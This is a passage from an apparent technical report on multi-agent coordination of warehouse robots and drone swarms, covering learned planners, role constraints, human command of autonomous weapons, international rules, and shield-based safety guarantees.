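In Zheng and colleagues' system, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning chooses the priority order, and the planner then finds the routes. The network loses reward for the distance the robots still have to travel, for robots that stand still throughout the next five steps, and for robots left without a route. On average, the robots completed 25 per cent more tasks with the network's priority orders than with random ones. The network learned to give priority to robots in congested areas, which helped to clear them.

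Confining learning to one part of the system is attractive mainly because a bad order can slow the fleet down but cannot put a collision into the plan. But the order also determines right of way, so an operator with a fixed traffic plan would have to limit which orders the network may choose. Learning also wasn't always better. With 80 robots on the Symbotic-style layout, Priority-Based Search completed 20.8 tasks per robot and the learned system completed 18.4.

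An operator can also leave task assignment to learning. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (2022), Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh and Dematic, which builds warehouse systems, studied warehouses where human pickers take items from shelves and load them onto robotic vehicles. In their system, a learned manager assigns each picker and vehicle to a zone, and a learned policy for each worker chooses a location within it. An ordinary route-finding program then guides the worker there.

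They compared this design with two of Dematic's standard rules. Under "Follow Me", a group of vehicles follows each picker. Under "Pick, Don't Move", each picker stays in one zone and the vehicles come to them. The figures are order lines picked per hour in Dematic's simulator. The learned system is the version that did best in the three larger layouts.

| Layout | Follow Me | Pick, Don't Move | Learned assignment |
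|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 901 | 784 | 1,028 |
| Medium | 1,098 | 982 | 1,242 |
| Large | 1,230 | 1,124 | 1,371 |
| Two halls joined by a passage | 568 | 677 | 804 |

Learned assignment beat the better of the two rules by 11 to 19 per cent. But the simulated pickers always went where the policy sent them, and Krnjaic and colleagues did not test what happens when a person takes another route or ignores an instruction.

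Their design still prescribed a good deal. For instance, it barred a picker from choosing a location that another picker was already heading for. The researchers acknowledge that such restrictions have a drawback, because a picker cannot walk ahead and wait for a vehicle. The zones also helped in a second simulation, which had picking robots instead of people. Workers of the same type that shared one network often collided or deadlocked. A manager that spread them across zones avoided the deadlocks and raised the pick rate in the larger layout from 72 to 85 per hour.

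### Amazon's fleet and DeepFleet

Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed one million robots in more than 300 facilities. It also introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that it said would coordinate the robots' movements and improve their travel time by 10 per cent.

*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, describes four models that forecast how robots will move. A central coordinator assigns the robots' tasks. The models learned by imitation from records of working fleets, not by reinforcement learning.

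Amazon's researchers tested the models on seven days of records from seven warehouse floors that they had kept out of training. Each model forecast the next 60 seconds. The best one predicted positions with an average error of 8.7 metres, after an adjustment for differences in timing. Its error in the share of time that robots spent delaying one another was 3.4 per cent, compared with 187 per cent for a model that treated the floor as an image.

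Prescribing the rules does not make a fleet fully predictable. An operator can know every rule and still not know where a queue will form in the next minute, so the company that wrote the rules still needs forecasts. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* lists congestion, deadlocks and traffic waves among the effects that emerge when hundreds of robots interact. It explains that accurately simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing, and that the fleet already uses all the available computing time to improve its plans.

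Amazon's accounts differ on how much it already uses DeepFleet. According to an Amazon Science article, DeepFleet can already help assign tasks and steer robots around congestion, with a 10 per cent gain in efficiency. But the same article describes congestion forecasts as the initial use and task assignment as a longer-term goal. The paper describes warehouse applications as still under development. Amazon doesn't explain in any of the three accounts how it arrived at the 10 per cent figure.

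Amazon is also interested in giving robots more freedom. Nebula's *Amazon patents robot coordination using machine learning* reports that the company has patented a system in which robots plan their own paths using a model trained in simulation, though a patent does not show that any warehouse uses the system. BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) describes an upgraded mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts, which changes how staff give instructions. None of these publications describes a working warehouse where robots choose their own moves using a policy trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning.

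### Roles as permitted actions

Even if robots choose their own moves, an operator can prescribe their roles. Soulé and colleagues developed a method for this, MOISE+MARL, which builds on MOISE+, an existing model for describing organisations of software agents. The designer defines roles, goals and missions (sets of goals), and states which missions each role may or must pursue.

The software converts these definitions into constraints and rewards for training:

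- A role becomes a list of permitted actions for each situation, based on what the agent observes now and what it has seen and done before. The designer gives the list a hardness c between 0 and 1. The agent must choose from the list with probability c and may otherwise choose any action.
- A role can also carry a penalty for actions that are not on the list.
- A mission becomes a bonus, which the agent earns when its history contains a sequence of events that marks a goal as reached.

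In simplified form, the reward at each step is

r = R + Σₘ bₘ/(1 − pₘ + ε) + (1 − c)q,

where R is the ordinary reward, bₘ is the bonus for mission m, and q is the penalty, a negative number. The value of pₘ is 1 for an obligatory mission and 0 for an optional one, and ε is a small positive number. If ε is 0.1, the method multiplies the bonus for an obligatory mission by 10 and the bonus for an optional one by about 0.9. At hardness 1 the penalty disappears, because the agent can no longer take an action that would incur it.

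In the aisle, the designer could give the westbound robot a role that permits only one action, "enter the bay", whenever the robot is beside the bay and sees another robot coming. The westbound robot could learn the rest of its driving freely. The role blocks actions as a shield does, but it enforces the designer's plan without checking that the permitted actions are safe.

After training, the method infers the agents' actual roles by grouping agents whose histories share a long common sequence of observations and actions. It identifies successful teams' goals and missions by clustering the situations those teams pass through. Organisational fit measures how closely the agents' behaviour matches this inferred organisation. A separate consistency score compares the inferred organisation with the one the designer assigned.

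Soulé and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. For each task, they used four algorithms to train agents without roles and kept the algorithm whose agents earned the most reward. They then trained new agents with that algorithm, adding roles and missions at hardness 1. The warehouse agents had roles such as "transporter" and "inventory manager". Arrows in the table point from the results for agents without roles to the results for agents with them.

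| Task | Role violations | Organisational fit | Reward | Consistency with assigned roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 7.8% → 0% | 0.50 → 0.90 | 257.4 → 307.1 | 0.88 |
| Predators hunting prey | 12.3% → 0% | 0.43 → 0.87 | 200.1 → 245.8 | 0.81 |
| Team cooking | 7.1% → 0% | 0.48 → 0.91 | 348.2 → 391.2 | 0.89 |
| Defending a computer network | 12.2% → 0% | 0.45 → 0.83 | 162.4 → 188.9 | 0.76 |

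Rewards also varied less between runs of the warehouse task, with a standard deviation of 13.8 instead of 18.9. The warehouse agents' score for performance under difficult conditions rose from 0.68 to 0.86.

### How much the roles achieved

Violations fell to zero because the software removes every forbidden action at hardness 1, so even an agent that has learned badly cannot violate its role. The 7.8 per cent is the rate at which agents without roles took actions that the roles would have forbidden.

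Penalties alone look much weaker than forbidding actions. In the cooking task at hardness 0, where penalties apply but nothing is forbidden, Soulé and colleagues report a violation rate of 7.1 per cent, the same as for agents without roles. Either the penalties had no effect or the two figures come from the same run. In both cases, the evidence supports forbidding actions rather than just discouraging them.

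Agents can have a high organisational fit without playing the roles they were meant to. If two warehouse robots consistently did each other's jobs, their behaviour would still fall into two clear, stable roles, so the fit could be high. The consistency score is the better test of conformity, and 0.88 is encouraging, but there is no consistency score for the agents without roles to compare it with. Analysts also have to adjust the clustering by hand, so the fit and consistency scores both depend partly on their choices.

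The 19 per cent rise in reward in the warehouse is more surprising, because restricting what agents may do cannot improve the best joint policy available to them. Restrictions can make a good policy easier to find, though, and Soulé and colleagues attribute the faster learning they observed to having fewer policies to search.

A comparison with a version that used roles but no missions suggests that missions produced much of the improvement. In the warehouse, roles alone produced less than half of the total gain in reward, raising it to 278.6, and raised organisational fit only to 0.61. In the cooking task, roles alone left the reward almost unchanged, at 348.9. Missions add bonuses during training, and the paper does not state whether the reported rewards exclude them. If the rewards include the bonuses, they account for part of the gain.

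Soulé and colleagues also note a potential bias in their tests. They designed the specifications to cover every observation the agents could receive, so no agent met a situation for which its role had no instructions. In a real warehouse that could happen, for example when a box falls off a shelf where nobody expected one.

### When conditions change

Critics of prescribed structure think its central weakness is that rules written for one set of conditions may work badly in another. Krnjaic and colleagues' results support this criticism. "Follow Me" was the better of the two standard rules in three layouts, but in the warehouse with two halls it picked 16 per cent fewer items than "Pick, Don't Move". Learned assignment did better than both rules in every layout, after training in each. Soulé and colleagues also expect their method to work less well where roles are unclear or change over time.

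The objection applies less to a central planner, because its reservation rules stay the same when routes change. If a box blocks cell 3, the operator marks the cell as closed and the next plan avoids it, without retraining. Learned components within such a planner can also tolerate some change. Zheng and colleagues trained their network on one Symbotic-style layout and tested it on four others, with longer or shorter aisles or rearranged loading docks. Its orders outperformed random ones on all of them, although every layout had to fit the same floor dimensions.

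Learned policies can be brittle too, and their failures are harder to notice. The robot that learned to drive straight round a blind corner cannot detect that traffic has doubled. When the rules are written down, software can stop the robot if an observation matches none of them. The designer has to build in this check, and a stopped robot may block an aisle, but the operator learns that the rules have a gap.

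Prescription works least well for things the operator doesn't control. A planner can't reserve road space for other companies' cars. Even in Amazon's own buildings, the Proteus robot moves carts through open areas where employees walk, and the company can't assign each employee a cell and a time step. Warehouse safety standards set separate requirements for machines near people. When someone leaves a pallet across a planned route, or a robot stops because no rule applies, a person may have to decide what the fleet does next.

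## The case for keeping a human in command

Those who want a human in command argue that some collective behaviour is too hard to foresee to be delegated to machines. They want a person to set the limits within which the group acts, be able to stop it, and answer for what it does. A warehouse fleet can usually stand still while a supervisor deals with a stray pallet, but drones have to stay in the air on limited batteries, and if they carry weapons, nobody can undo a wrong decision. This view depends most on legibility, because a commander who cannot anticipate what the group will do cannot set sensible limits or tell when to step in.

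The argument for keeping a human in command is that a court can try a commander who sent armed drones over a village, but it cannot try a neural network. This argument doesn't assume that people decide better than machines. An operator may be slower than the software and make more mistakes.

### What the Red Cross asks of a commander

The International Committee of the Red Cross has worked out the argument in detail for weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person activates it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. The weapon strikes when a sensor reading matches a general profile, such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle, so the user doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

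The laws of war require attackers to tell military targets from civilian ones, to avoid disproportionate harm and to take precautions. In the ICRC's view, only people can make these judgements. A commander who cannot choose each strike must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, which is possible only if the area and time in which it operates are tightly limited.

Limiting a drone's flight time sharply reduces the area its commander has to think about, because the area the drone can reach grows with the square of the time. At 20 m/s, a drone can reach any point within 12 km in ten minutes, an area of about 450 square kilometres. In two minutes it can reach only 18 square kilometres, which is 25 times smaller.

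The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, area, duration and scale, along with effective supervision and a way to deactivate the weapon. Armed forces already use some autonomous weapons to shoot down missiles, usually where there are no civilians, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time.

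The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is particularly concerned about machine learning that changes how a weapon works after activation. Australia, Britain and the United States have already retrained AI models on drones in flight, though on a surveillance mission, according to The War Zone's *Drone swarms got targeting system updates in flight in recent AUKUS demo*. A policy that stops learning before deployment avoids this problem but could still fail the ICRC's test, because if a swarm has learned its own way of dividing up targets, its commander may be unable to explain why a particular drone went where it did.

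*Swarm Robotics* (2020), by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), raised the issue of human command over swarms. UNIDIR's announcement, *The Advent of Robotic Swarms Will Further Complicate Multilateral Negotiations* (2020), warned that swarms would challenge both traditional military command and the already disputed idea of "meaningful human control".

### How people control drone swarms today

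The word "swarm" covers at least four ways of coordinating drones, which differ in how much an operator can know before take-off.

| Kind of coordination | What determines each drone's path | What the operator can know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-programmed light show | a route computed before take-off | where every drone should be at every second |
| Scripted formation | a fixed place relative to a leader or moving point | the shape of the group |
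| Rule-based swarm | hand-written rules about neighbours and surroundings | the rules, but not every pattern they produce |
| Learned coordination | a policy trained together with other agents | the reward and the test results |

The drones in a light show need not respond to one another, even though there can be thousands of them. In a rule-based swarm, each drone might keep a minimum distance from its neighbours, match their average heading and stay near their centre. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, describes swarms in which each robot decides its next action from what it perceives locally, while a human supervises without controlling every action.

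Most military drones still need their own pilot. Thales' *AI-Driven Swarm Control* explains that an operator usually flies one machine over a radio link from start to finish, so the supply of operators and radio spectrum limits the number of drones. *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, from FFI, Norway's defence research establishment, gives the same reason for the Norwegian Army's interest in swarms.

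Thales, a French defence company, began flight trials of its SwarmMaster system in 2026. The system is meant to let a single operator control drones that work together, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. Thales promises to keep a human in the loop, but in *SwarmMaster Droneteaming* it also advertises coordination on board the drones and a data link that is not permanent. While the link is down, the operator cannot stop the drones, so control depends on the limits set beforehand.

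Other trials have similar arrangements. Auterion (2026), a drone software company, reported that one operator in Florida commanded three strike drones that destroyed three targets. *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (Australian Department of Defence, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Australian, British and American soldiers programmed swarms that picked out targets in English woodland. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a simpler demonstration in which ten quadcopters flew in formation and relayed video to people on the ground.

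There is no public evidence that any of these systems coordinates through multi-agent reinforcement learning. Thales credits "intelligent agents", and an Airbus (2026) manager describes systems that can "think and work together", but these marketing phrases could equally describe hand-written rules or learned policies. The Swedish formation could have come from a script or from rules.

### A drone that chose its own target

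In September 2026 the technology press reported that a Swedish drone had chosen and bombed a target in a test. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, noted in the headline that the drone relied on a map drawn by humans. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian account, dates the strike to January. The drone found several objects on a snowy test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. People had defined the mission and its limits, and one pressed the start button. A pilot stood by with a working link but did not intervene.

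Scaleout, which developed the drone's AI, described either this test or a related one in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), which names a different aircraft and different targets. A trained vision network recognised vehicles, and a weighted formula ranked them using criteria that people can configure for each mission. The drone's ability to recognise vehicles was therefore learned, but engineers wrote the rule for which ones it should attack. They can inspect that rule if the drone makes a bad choice, but they can't use it to predict which vehicles the drone will find or whether it will recognise them correctly.

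The test involved a single drone. Scaleout calls coordination within a swarm the "logical next step", with drones dividing up search areas and handing targets to one another. If the drones learned how to do this through training, a commander who drew the same map and pressed the same button would know much less about what each drone would do.

### How many drones one person can supervise

Researchers estimate the number of robots one person can handle, called the fan-out, from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to get it ready for another such period. While one robot works alone, the operator can attend to NT/IT others, so

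fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

If a robot can be left alone for 60 seconds and needs 10 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 60/10 + 1 = 7. Doubling the neglect time to 120 seconds raises the fan-out to 13.

The formula assumes that the robots need help in an orderly sequence and that the operator switches between them instantly. If she needs five seconds to work out what each drone has been doing, the interaction time is 15 seconds and the fan-out is five. Random timing also causes queues. Suppose the two times are exponentially distributed with averages of 60 and 10 seconds. With seven drones, each request then waits about 16 seconds on average before the operator can start on it. A drone flying at 20 m/s travels more than 300 metres in that time.

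Cummings and Mitchell (2008) measured how long drones wait for an operator's attention in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. Including these delays cut the predicted number of simulated drones one operator could control by up to 67 per cent, which would reduce a capacity of seven drones to about two. The main cause was that operators lost track of the situation and did not notice that a drone needed them. Even when the drones were highly automated and operators only had to handle exceptions, capacity fell by 36 per cent.

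Fan-out also treats the robots as independent, but drones in a swarm share weather, radio links and software. If a gust or a jammed satellite signal means all seven need help at once, the last one waits a minute. Remote assistance for robotaxis can suffer the same kind of overload.

### Commanding a group as one unit

An operator can avoid these limits by giving one order to the whole group. An order such as "Search the area north of the river" takes about as long to give to a hundred drones as to seven. She can also change a setting such as the spacing between drones, place a virtual beacon that attracts nearby drones, or steer a few drones that the others follow.

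An operator who gives one order to a group of drones no longer knows what each drone is meant to do. If she sent drone 4 to the bridge herself and it leaves, she knows something is wrong. But if she told seven drones to watch seven places, they could divide the places among themselves in 5,040 ways, all consistent with her order. If drone 4 then leaves the bridge, it may have a fault, or the group may have reassigned it after another drone's battery ran low. She cannot tell which from its movement alone.

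Summaries of the group can hide problems too. A display might show only the centre of a 20-drone swarm to keep the screen readable. If one drone strays 100 metres, the centre moves by just 5 metres. But showing every drone in a larger swarm can give the operator too much to check. At two seconds each, checking 100 drones takes more than three minutes.

There is good evidence that one person can direct a very large group of robots. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines a US military research exercise in which a single commander directed a mixed swarm of drones and ground vehicles by choosing from a set of prepared tactics instead of steering individual machines. Estimates from body-worn sensors showed that the commander's workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the missions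 succeeded. However, a commander with a manageable workload can still be wrong about what the swarm will do next.

Whether human direction helps depends on the task. In *Towards Human Control of Robot Swarms*, Kolling, Nunnally and Lewis (2012) had people direct 50 to 200 simulated robots in a search task. A simple autonomous swarm did better than the human-directed robots in open spaces, but people who selected groups of robots and gave them orders did better in cluttered, complicated spaces.

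Redirecting a swarm also takes good timing. Suppose ten drones fly in single file through a gap between two buildings, one second apart. If the operator orders them to turn left when four are through, the other six are still on the wrong side of the buildings. If she had waited six more seconds, all ten could have turned together. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) tested this effect by having people choose when to order a simulated swarm into a new shape. With practice, participants came close to the best moment, and they did better when the display showed the quantities the robots were trying to agree on.

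These experiments suggest that operators can learn to anticipate a swarm if they practise with it and can see the right information. But the swarms followed behaviours that people had written. With a learned joint policy, designers may not know which quantities to display, and retraining could change the behaviour the operator has practised with.

### Whether supervision makes a swarm too slow

Critics reply that a swarm is useful because it acts faster than people can. Suppose 20 drones each find a possible target at the same moment, and an operator takes ten seconds to approve or reject each target. The operator finishes the last one after 200 seconds, by which time a vehicle moving at 10 m/s has travelled 2 km.

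General John Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, said of defending against enemy drones, "I'm just not sure any human can keep up with a drone swarm" (Defense One, 2021). He accepted that a person might have to make the first decision and wanted a discussion about how much human involvement was necessary after that. His example suits autonomy unusually well, since the targets are incoming machines and waiting is dangerous. It offers little evidence about how much human control is needed over a swarm looking for vehicles near a town.

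Jamming is a harder problem. A drone that needs permission for each strike cannot attack once the enemy blocks its radio. If it is instead programmed to carry on alone, nobody can call it back. Operators of drones that inspect crops or power lines can have them land when the link fails, but an army that did the same would let its enemy ground the swarm by jamming it.

The ICRC does not consider live supervision sufficient either. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, it says a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working means of doing so. It also warns that people tend to trust automated systems too much and can lose track of what is happening. A fast swarm on an unreliable link can deprive the operator of all three conditions at once.

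The case for human command is strongest for decisions made before launch. A commander then has time to choose the area, the types of target and when the mission must end, and software on each drone can enforce these limits without a radio link. But to set good limits, someone has to know what the swarm might do within them. A stop command is still a useful backup, but it has to suit the whole group, because if every drone flies straight home at the same height, their paths may cross.

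### Directive 3000.09

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

The directive calls for rigorous testing in realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. Operators need an interface they can readily understand, with clear ways to activate and deactivate the system. If machine learning changes how the system operates, the system must be tested again.

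Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they don't select people as targets. This exception covers much of what concerned General Murray. Testing is likely to be the most demanding requirement for a learned swarm, because "appropriate" judgement has no fixed measure and the directive sets no numerical failure rate.

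### The UN talks at the end of 2026

The directive binds only the US military. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states make decisions by consensus.

By August 2026 the CCW Group of Governmental Experts had a draft set of rules. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would also require human judgement and control, testing in realistic and varied environments, and adequate predictability and reliability in how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets.

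The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiation but wanted it to also ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the remaining weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus may carry soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon, and a general target profile would match it both times.

The member states met in Geneva in November and did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule a few opponents were enough to block negotiations.

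On 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide whether it should be binding only after it is drafted. Switzerland, which chaired the meeting, called the decision a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. At the end of 2026 there was still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons, so no such treaty set a standard for how well a commander must be able to predict a swarm's behavior.

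## Whether safety proved for one agent holds for the group

Most proofs behind fixed limits cover one agent, or one pair of agents, at a time. A fleet owner needs to know whether they still hold when hundreds of agents follow their limits at once. A guarantee against collisions can extend to the group if the agents' limits are compatible and every agent keeps to its own. A guarantee of progress does not extend in the same way. For example, four cars at a crossing can all keep to their limits and still be stuck waiting for one another.

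### Four careful cars

Four cars arrive at a crossing at the same time, one from each direction. They drive on the right, and all are going straight on. The crossing is divided into four squares, and each car's only rule is to enter a square only when it is clear. Each car's first square is clear, so all four enter.

| Car heading | Is in the square | Needs next | Finds there the car heading |
|---|---|---|---|
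| north | south-east | north-east | west |
| west | north-east | north-west | south |
| south | north-west | south-west | east |
| east | south-west | south-east | north |

All four cars are now permanently stuck, though none has broken the rule. Any three of them would get through, because one would have a free square ahead and would make room for the next by moving. Tests with two or three cars would therefore miss the deadlock. Telling each car to give way to the one on its right wouldn't help, since all four would then wait outside the crossing.

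The crossing is safe because two cars never share a square, but it lacks liveness, which would require every car to leave eventually. For robots, liveness means that each one eventually reaches its goal. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, write this as infₜ ‖pᵢ(t) − gᵢ‖ = 0, where pᵢ(t) is the position of robot i at time t and gᵢ is its goal.

A recording of a collision proves that a system is unsafe, but a recording of a waiting car usually cannot prove that the system lacks liveness, because the car might still leave a minute later. Operators can instead set a deadline that can be tested, such as "every car leaves within 60 seconds".

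Designers can also treat a known deadlock as an unsafe state. If they mark "all four squares full" as unsafe, a shield for the whole crossing will work backwards from that state and keep the fourth car out until another has left. This helps only with deadlocks that someone has described, and it doesn't guarantee that traffic will move, because four cars that never enter the crossing also satisfy the rule.

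### When an agent's limits contradict one another

The blocked cars at least have a safe action, which is to stay put. A drone with several neighbours may have none.

With the barrier function from the earlier drone example, h = d² − 4, and a rate limit of 1 per second, two drones 3 metres apart may approach each other at no more than (9 − 4)/6 = 0.83 m/s. Suppose a drone has one neighbour 3 metres to its west and another 3 metres to its east, and both fly towards it at 1.5 m/s. It must fly east at 0.67 m/s or more to respect the limit with its western neighbour, and west at 0.67 m/s or more to respect the limit with its eastern one. Climbing changes neither closing speed at that instant, so it satisfies neither condition, even though it might avoid the collision. No velocity meets both conditions, so a filter that looks for the closest permitted action has none to choose.

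Zhang and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of methods that set a separate condition for each pair of agents. Once engineers account for motor limits, there may be no action that satisfies every condition. Car-following rules avoid this problem because they only ever require a car to brake.

Drones can have a similar rule if each pair splits its limit on closing speed in half, so that each drone may fly towards the other at no more than 0.42 m/s. A hovering drone stays within its half of every limit, however many neighbours it has, provided it can stop in time. But if all the drones in a crowd hover, they are as stuck as the four cars. Under this rule, the drone in the middle is also safe only if its neighbours keep to their halves.

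### Promises that depend on one another

When one agent's safety depends on how the others behave, engineers use assume-guarantee reasoning. They prove that each agent meets its guarantee as long as the others meet theirs, then combine these results into a claim about the group. The argument looks circular because each proof assumes what the other proofs conclude.

A safety proof in which the agents' guarantees depend on one another is valid if each guarantee relies only on what has already happened. Suppose engineers can prove that every agent will meet its guarantee at step t + 1 if all agents have met theirs up to step t. If all the guarantees hold at the start, they hold at step 1, therefore at step 2, and so on.

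The same pattern fails for liveness. At the blocked crossing, it is true that "the northbound car eventually leaves if the westbound car does", and the matching statements for the other three cars are true as well. But all four are also true if no car ever leaves. To prove progress, some car must be able to go without relying on the others, for instance because it arrived first and has reserved its whole path.

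### From one shield to many

The simplest way to make agents' limits fit together is to have one component check them all. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) built such a component, a central shield, in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The shield checks the joint action the agents propose and, if it is unsafe, substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. In their example, two robots are next to each other in a corridor, and when one tries to move into the other's cell, the shield makes it stay where it is.

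The proof covers the whole group, but the computing needed to build the shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore also developed factored shields, each covering part of the joint state space, such as one area of a map. Agents join and leave a shield as they cross its borders. Each shield can handle only a few agents at once, but many shields together can cover a large group. In six test problems, both designs kept the agents safe throughout training. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses the term "dynamic shields" for a later variant that merges the shields of agents that come near each other.

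All these designs need access to several agents' chosen actions before any of them moves. A decentralised shield instead gives each agent its own list of permitted actions, which the agent can use without communicating. Every combination of actions from these lists must be safe, which can rule out good behaviour.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates what is lost when each agent is restricted separately. Its example has two agents, each with two actions, here called "go" and "wait". If only going together is unsafe, a central shield permits the other three combinations. But if each agent may do only what is safe whatever the other does, neither is ever allowed to go, so the agents are safe but deadlocked.

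Melcer, Amato and Tripakis found a less restrictive method in 2022. According to Adalat and colleagues, it begins with one joint action known to be safe, then adds actions to each agent's list as long as every combination stays safe. In the example, it could begin with both agents waiting and add "go" to the first agent's list, but it could not then add "go" to the second's. The first agent gets right of way only because the software considered it first, so an operator should check the resulting convention against the traffic plan. The method keeps the central shield's guarantee and needs no messages, but it generally permits less than the central shield. Work continues on agents that see only part of the situation, for example in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

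### Shields that include promises

An agent's list of allowed actions can be longer if other agents guarantee something about their own behavior. Brorholt and colleagues put the agents in an order and let each one rely only on guarantees from agents earlier in it, which keeps the reasoning sound by preventing circular dependence. This suits a line of cars, where each follows the one ahead, but not the four-way crossing, where each car depends on the next one around and none can be placed first.

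The contract-based shields that Adalat and colleagues presented in June 2026 allow circular promises. A contract consists of one promise per agent, and software checks the whole set at once. It certifies a contract under two conditions:

- The promises, taken together, imply the safety rule for the group.
- From the starting state, every agent has at least one permitted action, and every combination of permitted actions leads to a state where the same is true again.

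The proof uses induction over time, like the valid form of circular reasoning above. It assumes that the software's model includes everything relevant to safety and that every agent always picks from its list. For the method to work without messages, each agent must also be able to deduce its list from what it observes.

In one test, two helper agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third agent, the runner, goes through to a goal. The safety rule requires that the runner always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without promises, the runner's shield keeps it out of the doorways altogether, because a helper might step off a plate. Under a contract, both helpers promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the shield lets the runner through.

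Adalat and colleagues ran six simulated tasks. In three of them, including this one and a warehouse queue, no set of local shields could enforce the chosen rule without promises. In the other three, local shields could enforce the rule without promises, but contracts raised the reward close to that of a shielded system with central control.

The drawback is that the software has to search for contracts. For a line of three cars, two of which the system controlled, it examined 12,001 candidate contracts and certified 22. No task had more than three agents. If each agent had 100 possible promises, two agents would have 10,000 combinations and ten agents would have 10²⁰, so larger groups will need a better way to search. Training with contracts took about an hour or less per run, not counting the time spent finding them.

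The contracts also cannot guarantee progress, because Adalat and colleagues write them in a version of temporal logic that has operators for "next" and "always" but none for "eventually". In a task with trains on a single track, they made deadlock a forbidden state, as one could for the four cars, but the reward still had to encourage the trains to move.

### One barrier function for a group of any size

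A group of a thousand drones is far too large for any of these searches. Researchers at MIT have instead developed graph control barrier functions. Each agent's function depends only on the agent's own state and the neighbours and obstacles it senses, so the same function works with two neighbours or ten.

*Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) proves that a group with a given number of agents stays safe if every agent obeys the usual barrier condition for a valid graph control barrier function. Zhang and colleagues extend the proof to groups of any size. Both theorems assume that a valid function exists. In practice, the agents use a neural network, which the researchers call a candidate function. Training adjusts the network to satisfy the condition on sampled states, but this does not show that it satisfies the condition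 everywhere. The trained system performed well in experiments, but the safety guarantee applies to it only if the network is a valid function.

The researchers trained the system with eight agents and tested it with more than 1,000 in simulations without obstacles. It did up to 20 per cent better than the best hand-designed barrier method in groups of up to 256, and up to 40 per cent better than leading reinforcement learning methods with 1,024 agents. It also flew eight small drones that had to swap places. The 2023 version switched between one controller for reaching the goal and another for safety, which sometimes caused deadlocks. The newer version uses a single controller trained for both. In crowded two-dimensional spaces, its success rate was over 95 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for the 2023 version. With more complicated dynamics, the rates were over 55 per cent and under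 10 per cent.

### Proof and measurement in the constraint-manifold method

Another method from June 2026 avoids learning the safety function. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, let a learned policy choose a nearby waypoint for each agent every eight time steps. A fixed controller then steers the agent towards it. The controller enforces

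h = (r + δ)² − ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖² ≤ 0, with δ = d₀ + v²/(2a),

where r is the safety radius, d₀ a fixed margin, v the closing speed and a the available braking. Here h is negative when the pair is safe, the reverse of the earlier convention.

The controller adds a variable μ for the remaining margin, so that h + μ = 0. It then removes any part of the intended movement that would break this equation. Because μ stays above zero, h stays below zero. The controller computes the corrected movement directly from a formula, whereas a barrier-function filter must solve an optimisation problem at every step. The researchers estimate that this cut training time from about 137 hours to 9.

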